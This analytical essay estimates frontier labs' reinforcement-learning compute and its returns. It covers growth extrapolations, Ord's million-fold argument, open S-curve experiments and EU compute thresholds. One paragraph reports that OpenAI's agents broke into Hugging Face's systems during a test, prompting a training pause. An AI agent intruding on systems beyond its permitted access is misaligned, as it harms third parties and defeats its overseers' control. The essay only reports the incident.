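OpenAI has apparently published no RL compute ratio for any model after o3. Estimates for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, therefore rely on extrapolating from the tenfold increase between o1 and o3, or on indirect clues such as cluster sizes and the number of tokens a model needs to solve a problem.

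### Turning one ratio into a growth rate

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026, assuming that the tenfold increase would repeat every three to five months.

If RL compute grows tenfold in d days, then

growth per year = 10^(365/d)

OpenAI previewed both o1 and o3 before releasing them, so an analyst can measure the interval between them, d, in several ways. An interval of three months gives 10,000-fold growth a year, and five months gives about 250-fold. The difference is this large because d is in the exponent.

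The table shows three of them. The last three columns give the month in which RL compute would match the total compute of the largest training runs, for the low, middle and high estimates of o3's RL compute. These dates are based on the assumption that the largest runs used 1e26 FLOP when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and that this amount has grown fourfold a year since.

| Interval | Days | Growth per year | o3 at 1e23 | o3 at 5e23 | o3 at 1e25 |
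|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to o3's preview | 99 | 4,900× | April 2026 | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| o1's full release to o3's release | 132 | 580× | September 2026 | May 2026 | October 2025 |
| o1-preview to o3's release | 216 | 50× | January 2028 | May 2027 | March 2026 |

With the same tenfold step, the meeting point ranges from August 2025 to January 2028. If the largest runs started at 4.6e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, the dates in the middle row would be about four months later.

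The 99-day interval is the hardest to defend, because the tenfold figure presumably describes the released o3 and not the preview. The 132-day interval matches Epoch AI's remark that o3 came out four months after o1. But OpenAI published scores for o1 itself in September 2024, which means that much of its training must have been finished by then. This supports the 216-day interval, which gives the slowest growth. OpenAI may have trained o1 further before its full release in December, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the rates in the last two rows.

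Release dates are a poor substitute for training dates. Counting from o1's full release to o3's preview, 15 days later, would give an absurd growth factor of about 10^24 a year. Even shortening the 132 days by two weeks doubles the annual growth factor, from 580 to about 1,200.

Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI also increased RL compute tenfold, from Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI presented the two models 142 days apart, a rate of about 370-fold a year. This is some evidence that OpenAI's step was not a one-off, but xAI was catching up with a method its rivals had already developed, and a company that is catching up can increase its RL compute faster than the leader. Each step also compares only two models, so neither shows that growth continued at the same rate afterwards.

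### Why RL compute cannot keep growing tenfold

Suppose RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute. If the developer keeps pretraining the same and multiplies RL compute by k, total training compute grows by

(1 + kr) / (1 + r)

The increase is negligible when r is small and approaches k when r is large. Turning the formula around gives the amount by which RL can grow if the developer's total grows only fourfold, the yearly rate Epoch AI gave for the largest runs in May 2025:

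k = (4(1 + r) − 1) / r

| RL as a fraction of pretraining (r) | Growth in total compute when RL grows tenfold | Growth in RL when the total grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.09× | 304× |
| 0.05 | 1.4× | 64× |
| 0.1 | 1.8× | 34× |
| 1 | 5.5× | 7× |
| 10 | 9.2× | 4.3× |

A developer that uses 1 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining can increase its RL compute about 300-fold in a year without exceeding the usual growth in its total training compute. If it already uses equal amounts for both, it can increase RL compute only sevenfold, or less if it also increases pretraining compute.

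Ord uses the same arithmetic. In November 2025 he estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled, and he wrote that another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. If RL and pretraining each make up half of the current total, the formula gives a factor of 500,000 instead, because the developer does not have to scale up pretraining, but neither increase is feasible.

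The value of r depends on the unit. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero it was about 0.04 in GPU-hours and 0.003 in FLOP. A company pays for GPU-hours, so its budget starts to limit RL well before the two stages are equal in FLOP.

The fourfold rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Josh You of Epoch AI explained to Transformer why growth can't be much faster. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for about three months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Releasing a model with a hundred times the compute every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he calls unrealistic. Releasing one every three years might be feasible, with capacity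 growing fivefold a year.

These limits apply to the largest runs, and most leading models are well below them. According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. RL compute can therefore equal a model's own pretraining compute and still fall far short of the largest training runs, which were the subject of Epoch AI's forecast.

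### GPT-5 and the larger model before it

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's RL compute was 10 to 200 per cent of its pretraining compute. Its median estimate for the two together is about 5e25 FLOP, and the total is probably under 1e26. At the median total, RL would account for between 4.5e24 and 3.3e25 FLOP. Ten times the middle estimate for o3 is 5e24, just inside that range, but ten times the high estimate is 1e26, which is probably more than GPT-5's total training compute.

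Epoch AI judges that GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in February 2025, very likely used more compute than GPT-5. Outsiders can check this with the hardware formula. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30 per cent utilisation, this gives between 9e25 and 4.3e26 FLOP. A LessWrong post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates 3e26 FLOP, assuming 100,000 H100s, three months and 40 per cent utilisation. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, GPT-4.5 would match GPT-5's 5e25 FLOP only if utilisation were as low as 16 per cent.

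The estimate for GPT-5 is the weaker one in this comparison. Its low price suggests a small model, but developers can train a small model on a very large amount of text. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, an open model released two days before GPT-5, gives 2.1 million H100-hours of training for a model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is enough to train on about 100 trillion tokens, or nearly 20,000 per active parameter (fewer if the hours include RL). If OpenAI had trained a model with 250 billion active parameters on 300 trillion tokens, pretraining alone would have taken 4.5e26 FLOP, as much as the highest estimate for GPT-4.5. There's no evidence that GPT-5 had such a long pretraining run, but its apparent size doesn't rule one out.

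Epoch AI attributes the smaller total to the return on post-training. It says that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training matches the performance previously achieved with $200 million and $2 million. Total spending falls by a factor of nine and r rises from 0.01 to 0.1, although spending on RL has not increased. A rising share is therefore not evidence of rising RL compute unless pretraining compute stayed the same.

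The saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark. The dollar amounts are also rough, since a footnote in the same article gives GPT-4.5's expected cost as only slightly less than Grok 4's, which was about $500 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI can only infer from outside the company why it didn't. It thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and may have lacked enough problems to train the model on. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, because Anthropic's models had been better at coding and people had expected something called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

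OpenAI did not necessarily spend less on developing GPT-5. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5's whole development probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's. The spending figures rely on data from The Information and assume that OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over several years in a particular way. At $2 per H100-hour, 5e25 FLOP would cost about $90 million if the whole run achieved 30 per cent utilisation, and about $190 million if half the FLOP were used for RL at 10 per cent. These costs are about 1 and 2 per cent of the projected 2025 spending, so total training compute can fall from one model to the next while the research budget nearly doubles.

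Epoch AI also asks whether a model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training data for it. If that compute counted and GPT-4.5 had written training data for GPT-5, GPT-5's total would exceed GPT-4.5's by definition.

### Inferring RL compute from the number of tokens

OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-5 plot scores against the number of tokens a model writes. Ord reads from them that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and on GPQA Diamond. An earlier OpenAI chart shows a gap of about the same size between o1 and o3, and OpenAI had said that training compute increased tenfold between those two models. Ord writes that the new gap "would fit the expected pattern" of another tenfold increase in RL.

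This is careful wording for a consistency check, and it should not be repeated as "GPT-5 used ten times o3's RL compute." Even if ten times the RL compute cuts the tokens needed to a third, other changes could have the same effect, so a model that needs a third of the tokens didn't necessarily have ten times the RL compute.

The calibration is also imprecise. Since Ord takes RL to be worth half as much as test-time compute on a log scale, a threefold saving in tokens corresponds to 3² = 9 times more RL compute. If the true saving is between 2.5 and 3.5 times, a small difference on such a chart, the RL ratio is between about 6 and 12. If better algorithms and data account for a 1.5-fold saving, only a twofold saving is left to attribute to RL compute, which corresponds to a fourfold increase. If other improvements account for the whole saving, RL compute need not have grown at all.

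There is good reason to think other improvements matter. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also trains its own coding models, called Composer. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that lowering the model's pretraining loss improved its performance after RL. Gains from a better base model can therefore be mistaken for gains from more RL, and OpenAI may have changed base models between o3 and GPT-5.

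Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2 without a new base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits more training, harder tasks and new learning methods. One method is for rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a single reward at the end gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor inserts a short hint at the faulty step, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it. The change applies to that one step, so the model learns more from the same rollout. Cursor also used 25 times more synthetic tasks than before, but this figure can't be converted to compute without knowing how many attempts the model made at each task.

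A developer can also train for brevity directly. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it trained the model to think very little on easy problems and to keep going on hard ones. Average token use therefore depends partly on what the developer rewarded.

GPT-6 Astra presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of writing software exploits with "substantially fewer output tokens". OpenAI attributes the model as a whole to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, and also says Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. Ord's rule would attribute the entire token saving to RL, contrary to OpenAI's description.

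Ord's inference can't serve as a second measurement of the growth rate, because its tenfold increase from o3 to GPT-5 comes from assuming that the relation between o1 and o3 still held. A tenfold increase in the 113 days between the two releases would be about 1,700-fold a year.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Cursor made the clearest statement of 2026 in February, when it said it had built Composer 1.5 by scaling RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" and had used more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model. Because the base model did not change, the total-cost formula applies directly. If RL made up nearly all the post-training, r ended above 1 and must have started above 0.05, so the model's total training compute grew by a factor of at least 1.9.

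The statement has no unit, however. If Cursor was counting GPU-hours, RL may have used well under half as many FLOP as pretraining. The announcement also doesn't name the base model, and RL compute can more easily exceed pretraining compute when the base model is small. RL equal to DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would be 3e24 FLOP, while RL equal to a tenth of GPT-4.5's pretraining would be 3e25 FLOP on the LessWrong estimate.

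The ratio of RL to pretraining compute became harder to define with Composer 2. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, continued pretraining it on code-focused data, and then ran RL. The ratio would be far higher if it left out Moonshot's pretraining.

In May 2026 Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using "10x more total compute". If r had been 1 and pretraining compute had stayed the same, a tenfold total would require 19 times as much RL compute. With a new pretraining run, most of the increase could be pretraining instead, and the announcement does not give the split. xAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have given no comparable ratio or share for their own later models.

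A pause in training led OpenAI to disclose some information about its RL in 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the phrase with the plural "runs". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August, and said the delayed runs were for future versions of Astra.

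An analyst can conclude that OpenAI plans RL runs of different sizes and considers the largest ones important enough to report on separately. "Largest" is relative to OpenAI's other RL plans, and the company did not give the number of chips, the duration or the ratio to pretraining. The run restarted only six days before the launch of Astra, so its compute does not belong in an estimate for the model OpenAI released. The pause adds to the doubts about growth rates based on release dates, because a delay for safety work lengthens the interval between releases regardless of how much compute was used.

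OpenAI has said more about Astra's total. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called it its largest training run ever and said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that these were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The article once describes them as 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, because each rack of this type holds 72 GPUs and the total would be 7.2 million.

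With a peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP per second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent utilisation,

100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 6.5e24 FLOP a day

At that rate, the cluster would pass the 3e26 estimate for GPT-4.5 in 46 days. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, but frontier runs normally take longer. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. That prediction looks correct, provided "largest" refers to compute and not only to the number of chips.

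OpenAI did not divide the total between pretraining and RL. It said other models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, but it is unclear whether the total includes their compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". Some of that work is RL and some could be testing, but he gives no figure.

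The new chips also make comparisons with 2025 less reliable. *How to update if pre-training is dead* points out that one of these 72-chip racks has 13.7 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a model with 7 trillion parameters in 8-bit form. Developers previously had to spread models with 1 to 3 trillion parameters over as many as four smaller machines. Generating text with a large model should therefore be more efficient on the new hardware, and ten times the GPU-hours in 2026 could mean well over ten times the FLOP of 2025.

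### Whether the 2025 forecast held

Nobody outside the companies can say whether RL compute caught up with the largest training runs by 2026. The best evidence that it did is xAI's chart for Grok 4, which shows RL equal to pretraining in a run that Epoch AI considered the largest known. But the chart more plausibly shows GPU-hours than FLOP. Cursor used more compute for RL than had been used to pretrain its model, but that is an easier target than matching the largest runs. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close, and Transformer reported around the same time that the costs of post-training and pretraining were becoming comparable. Both were informed opinions, not based on new measurements.

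If the forecast did come true, that was partly luck, because Epoch AI started from an estimate for R1 that was about 64 times too high in FLOP. The error would have mattered less if o3 was already well above R1, as Epoch AI suspected it might be.

The forecast that growth would have to slow down is easier to test. OpenAI released Astra 505 days after o3. If RL compute had kept growing 580-fold a year from the middle estimate for o3, Astra's RL would have taken 3.3e27 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of the new chips would need 514 days to do this, which is longer than the whole interval even without pretraining. Starting from the low estimate for o3, the RL would take 103 days at 30 per cent utilisation and 308 days at 10 per cent, which is possible but difficult. Growth of 4,900-fold a year would have required more than five years even from the low estimate. At 50-fold a year, the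 middle estimate leads to about 1.1e26 FLOP, or 17 days at 30 per cent utilisation and 52 at 10 per cent. OpenAI could therefore have sustained the slowest of the three rates up to Astra, but almost certainly not the tenfold growth every four months that Epoch AI had extrapolated.

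## Judging what the charts say about returns to RL compute

Whether a developer should pay for more RL depends on how much the extra compute improves accuracy. Toby Ord concludes, mainly from OpenAI's charts, that it adds very little. He estimates that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more RL compute.

### From two slopes to a factor of 10,000

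Ord reads the o1 panels as showing that AIME accuracy rises by about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute and by 30 points for each tenfold increase in test-time compute. He rounds the RL slope to half the test-time slope, so RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. Accuracy in the test-time panel climbs from about 20 to 80 per cent over two factors of ten, so the same climb would take four factors of ten in RL, or 10,000 times more compute. Ord also equates 10 times more RL compute with about 3 times more test-time compute, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

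The training panel covers only 33 to 66 per cent, so the 10,000 figure requires extending its line in both directions. The o3 launch chart covers the missing range, rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over four tenfold increases in compute, or 15.5 points per increase. Ord takes this as some confirmation of his rule. But the chart isn't a fully independent check, because it comes from the same company, uses another version of the same exam and may include some of the same training. OpenAI also credited o3's gains to better algorithms as well as more compute. If the algorithms helped, compute alone added less than 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which would strengthen Ord's case.

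Without the rounding, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times as much RL compute at 16.5 points per factor of ten, and about 7,400 times as much at 15.5. His figure of 10,000 is a little high but is the right order of magnitude.

The test-time slope has broader support. Ord finds that scores rise by nearly the same amount, from 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times more test-time compute, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME and for many OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1. He concedes that other combinations of model and test level off below 80 per cent or have a different, often worse, slope.

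He has only OpenAI's charts for the RL slope. He argues that rival models are about as good as OpenAI's, which suggests that no other company's RL scales notably better. This inference is weak because a rival could reach the same score with a steeper slope and less RL compute, and the rivals haven't disclosed how much they used.

### From 10,000 to a million

Ord also compares RL with pretraining, which OpenAI's charts don't cover. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. To convert this into thinking time, he cites Jones (2021), a study of board games, and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) of Epoch AI. He says both estimate that matching 100 times more training takes roughly 1,000 times more test-time compute, or three factors of ten. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute, so the same gain would take six, or 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

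| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| RL has about half the slope of test-time compute on AIME | OpenAI's o1 charts |
| 100× more thinking is worth 10,000× more RL | The o1 charts extended in a straight line, with support from the o3 chart |
| One GPT generation is 100× more pretraining | The history of OpenAI's models |
| 100× more training is worth 1,000× more thinking | Two studies that predate o1 |
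| One GPT generation is worth 1,000,000× more RL | All of the above, assumed to hold for the same models and tasks |

Ord calls the million-fold figure an educated guess, and small errors in its inputs change it a lot because they affect the exponent. Using the measured slope ratio of 0.55 instead of one half lowers it to about 285,000. Assuming that 100 times more training is worth 300 times more thinking, instead of 1,000, lowers it to about 90,000. Making both changes lowers it to about 32,000. Ord gave a factor of 100,000 when he discussed the essay with readers online.

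The board-game study is an odd source for this purpose because Jones trained his agents by having them play against themselves, which is a form of RL. RL compute was worth more than test-time compute in his setting, whereas Ord finds it worth less for o1. This difference suggests that exchange rates between training and thinking vary a lot from one kind of system to another, so it is risky to multiply a rate from one setting by a rate from another. It doesn't show that Ord misread OpenAI's charts.

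The factor of 10,000 fairly summarises two charts, while the factor of a million depends mostly on assuming that the older exchange rate applies to reasoning models. Only the larger figure supports Ord's claim that further RL scaling cannot feasibly deliver even one more GPT-sized jump. He illustrates that figure by imagining every GPU in xAI's Colossus data centre replaced with five new data centres of the same size.

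### What could flatten the training line

Ord says that the poor scaling fits with how little information RL provides. During pretraining a model can learn something from every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then get a single mark for the answer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that an hour of RL training gives a model between a thousand and a million times less to learn from than an hour of pretraining.

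A LessWrong reader pointed out that a constant handicap can't explain a shallower slope. Ord replied that he had meant to connect two large effects qualitatively, and agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit. The handicap has to grow during training to flatten the line.

The two of them then found a way it could, which is that rollouts get longer as the model learns to reason. Ord reads DeepSeek's chart for R1-Zero as showing answers lengthening steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 training steps, or about one extra token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of steps, so a developer who uses 100 times more compute gets only 10 times more steps.

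Suppose accuracy rises by s points for each tenfold increase in steps. With steps proportional to the square root of compute C,

accuracy = a + s·log10(√C) = a + (s/2)·log10(C)

The slope against compute is half the slope against steps. More generally, if length grows as the number of steps to the power k, the slope against compute is the slope against steps divided by k + 1.

R1-Zero's answers did not start at zero length, so the effect in its case was a little smaller. With a starting length of 500 tokens and an increase of 1.06 per step, the tokens generated for each rollout slot in the batch come to

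500n + 0.53n²

after n steps. That is 740,000 tokens at step 800 and 38 million at step 8,000. Ten times the steps took 51 times the tokens, and the slope against compute was 58 per cent of the slope against steps. Attention also costs more per token in long answers, which would flatten the line further.

This accounts for a good part of Ord's result. He argues that RL needs three times as many factors of ten as pretraining does (six instead of two), and longer rollouts can account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the older exchange rate between training and thinking. The reader guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pretraining, so a GPT-sized gain would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. That is still a large increase, but far less than the million times that Ord's six factors of ten imply.

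A model also learns less from a problem once it usually solves it. GRPO and similar methods train the model by comparing several of its answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing when all of them are right. With 16 answers per problem, a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time gets all of them right in about 19 per cent of cases. At a success rate of 99 per cent, this happens in about 85 per cent of cases, so most of the compute used on that problem doesn't improve the model.

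Developers can partly correct for this by choosing harder problems. The LessWrong reader expected better data to improve returns for a related reason. RL started from such a small base that adding compute was at first much cheaper than adding problems, and models may have begun to overfit to the problems they had. Once RL compute becomes expensive, companies will have more reason to pay for new problems, and the slope should move back towards that of pretraining. If so, OpenAI's charts date from a period when compute and data were unusually poorly balanced.

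### Whether RL raises the limit on longer thinking

Another reader questioned whether RL and test-time compute are substitutes at all. Ord's comparison uses the part of the test-time curve where accuracy is still rising, but every such curve eventually levels off, and RL may raise its ceiling. Suppose that longer thinking takes one model to 60 per cent at most and a model with more RL to 90 per cent. No amount of test-time compute could then replace the extra RL for reaching 70 per cent.

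The reader proposed a test using Grok 4, which had probably received at least 10,000 times more RL than some early version. If Ord's rule held generally, that early version should match the finished model when given 100 times more thinking, but the reader evidently doubted that it would.

Ord replied that he agreed about the benefit and had said so in the essay. He had compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. At an equal number of tokens, RL gave a noticeable but modest improvement. It also let the model make good use of answers about 30 times longer, which contributed much more to the gain. His point was that RL of this kind added perhaps 1 per cent to the cost of training, while answers 30 times longer multiply the cost of every use.

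That reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. If RL helps mostly by making longer thinking useful, the two slopes don't measure two separate ways of improving a model. OpenAI didn't say how much thinking time it allowed in the training panel, so the 16.5 points may come partly from answers getting longer during training. The 10,000-fold rule also can't be extended to a model with no RL, because that model may be unable to use the extra thinking.

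The reader accepted that RL would become harder to scale but expected the next three orders of magnitude to bring at least as much benefit as the last three, because each would allow even longer thinking. The reader also expected users to pay for that thinking, because models that could do longer and more complex tasks would be worth much more to them. Ord doubted that users would pay enough, since many consumers spend about $1 a day on AI subscriptions and he thought $10 was about the most that most people would pay in the near future. Thinking per query could then grow tenfold once, and afterwards only as fast as costs fell, which he estimated at about half an order of magnitude a year.

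How long the higher cost lasts depends on how fast the cost of a given level of capability falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a result that is 100 times too expensive today becomes affordable in two to three years, compared with four years at Ord's rate. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's includes savings from replacing a large model with a smaller one. Epoch AI also warns that the decline may slow, and that models heavily compressed in this way seem more brittle.

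A further objection was that RL can teach skills that a model can't acquire from text. A developer can build an environment for a particular job and use RL to train the model in it, even if the web contains few examples of that job done well. The reader who raised this thought that even if the best use of 1e28 FLOP put 5 per cent into RL for abilities either method could teach, RL might in practice take 70 per cent, because the abilities that only RL can teach would be worth more. Ord answered that what mattered most to him was that RL alone would add little to benchmark performance, even if companies kept using it. The reader replied that RL can develop particular skills, and that with enough of them further general improvement might not be essential.

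Ord softened his conclusions between his October essay and his November preprint. In the essay, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from 10 times more RL and wrote that "we may have lost the ability" to turn compute into intelligence effectively. When a reader quoted this to him, he conceded that it sounded stronger than he had intended. In the preprint, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL and wrote that we may be losing the ability. OpenAI's models have improved since then, but their scores don't show how much of the gain came from RL.

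### S-shaped curves in open experiments

The most direct evidence on how RL scales comes from researchers who controlled the training themselves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study by researchers at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to compare training methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the model on about 52,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 similar held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each.

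They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the average success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This formula separates the ceiling from the efficiency, while a straight line on a log axis combines them into one number, the slope.

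The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the early part of a run and predicting the rest. For their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the first 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted performance up to 45,000. Both runs followed the predicted curves closely. Repeating one training run three times gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, and they used this as their margin of error.

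They found that ceilings differ between methods. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing a popular formula for updating the weights with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. Other choices, such as how to average the results within a batch, mainly affected efficiency. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, so a steep early slope can be a poor guide to which method will perform best at larger budgets.

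The study isn't entirely consistent about which choices raise the ceiling and which mainly affect efficiency. Its summary puts the selection of training problems in the efficiency group, but in one experiment, permanently dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time also raised the ceiling. When the researchers removed single components from their finished method, most versions still reached a similar ceiling. The effect of any one choice seems to depend on the others.

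If the slope is shallow because rollouts are getting longer, a developer could cap their length. The researchers did this by cutting off the model's thinking and telling it to answer. But when they raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, progress was slower at first and the ceiling was higher, so a short limit speeds up early training but worsens the final result. Model size also mattered. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's RL compute and had a much higher ceiling.

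These results contradict the idea that RL has a single rate of return, but they don't refute Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, because the models were smaller and the fits used problems similar to those in training, not AIME. The researchers also scaled compute by training repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, the situation in which the LessWrong reader expected returns to fall. They leave to future work how the curve changes with more problems or more pretraining.

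### Fitting the same formula to OpenAI's charts

If OpenAI's points are the middle of an S-curve, as Ord presumes, the formula above also applies to the accuracies he read from them. With a starting rate of zero, reaching 80 per cent of the ceiling takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute as reaching 20 per cent.

| Chart | Assumed ceiling | B | Compute from 20 to 80 per cent of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
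| o1, test-time compute | 100% | 0.60 | 100× |
| o1, RL compute | 100% | 0.30 | 11,000× |
| o3 launch, RL compute | 100% | 0.33 | 4,500× |
| o1, RL compute | 75% | 0.49 | 300× |

Replacing the straight line with an S-curve does not by itself overturn Ord's result. If the curve's ceiling is 100 per cent, the exponent for RL is half the exponent for thinking, and the factor stays near 10,000.

The assumed ceiling matters much more. If o1's training could raise its score no higher than 75 per cent at the thinking time OpenAI allowed, the same two endpoints give an exponent of 0.49, not far below the 0.60 for thinking. RL would then have been efficient but close to its limit. Halfway along the axis, the curve would be at about 53 per cent and a straight line at 49.5, a difference an outsider could easily miss in a handful of scattered points. A ceiling of 75 isn't absurd for o1, which scored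 74.4 per cent in a table in the same post. OpenAI later reached 88 per cent with o3 but had changed the training by then, and the open experiments show that such changes can move the ceiling.

The open runs also rose far more steeply. In one comparison with a common ceiling, the best method had an exponent of about 2, so going from 20 to 80 per cent of the possible gain took only 4 times as much compute. Part of the contrast may come from the different tests and from leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run. But OpenAI's long, gentle line may also combine several steep curves, each of which began to level off before OpenAI added harder problems, longer rollouts or a better algorithm. In that case the slope mostly reflects how quickly OpenAI improved its training and doesn't predict what more compute would do if the training stayed the same.

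### A flattening line and a test that is too easy

The slope an analyst measures depends on which part of the curve the chart covers, even when the ceiling and exponent are fixed. The next table uses an invented model with B = 0.5 and a ceiling of 100 per cent on two tests. The model needs 100 times more compute on the harder test to reach the same score.

| RL compute (relative) | Easier test | Harder test |
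|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 100 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 76% |

The score on the easier test rises by 26 points per factor of ten between 0.1 and 10 units of compute, but by only about 10 between 10 and 1,000 units. Over that second range, the model still gains 26 points per factor of ten on the harder test, so an analyst who saw only the easier test's scores there would wrongly conclude that RL had stopped improving the model.

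This doesn't explain the difference between the two o1 panels. Both are centred near 50 per cent, where an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 is steepest, so if anything OpenAI's choice of range makes the comparison fairer. The problem is more serious for the o3 chart, which ends at 88 per cent. A single S-curve through its two endpoints rises about 17 points over the first tenfold increase in compute, 19 over the second, 16 over the third and 11 over the last. Another tenfold increase after o3 would add 6 points and the one after that 3, even with B unchanged.

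A real limit on OpenAI's method would look much the same. If the method's ceiling were 92 per cent instead of 100, the first tenfold increase in compute after o3 would raise the score to about 90.5 per cent rather than 94. A year's AIME has 30 problems across two papers, so the difference is about one problem.

A second training curve on a harder test could distinguish between the two explanations, but Ord knew of no such curve from OpenAI for any benchmark other than AIME. The developer could also plot the model's success on held-out problems of the kind it trained on. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while success on held-out problems was still rising.

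## Deciding whether a model crosses a legal compute threshold

Whether a model crosses a legal compute threshold depends on how much compute the developer used, regardless of how much the model improved. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 1e25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets one at 1e26 operations. Reinforcement learning compute counts towards both, but outsiders usually have only estimates of the totals.

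### How the EU counts RL

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 1e25 FLOP, according to the July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

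Article 51 doesn't mention RL, so the details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", especially compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. They must also count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including data they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. The example isn't about RL, but rollouts are also model-generated training data, so the natural reading is that discarded rollouts count too.

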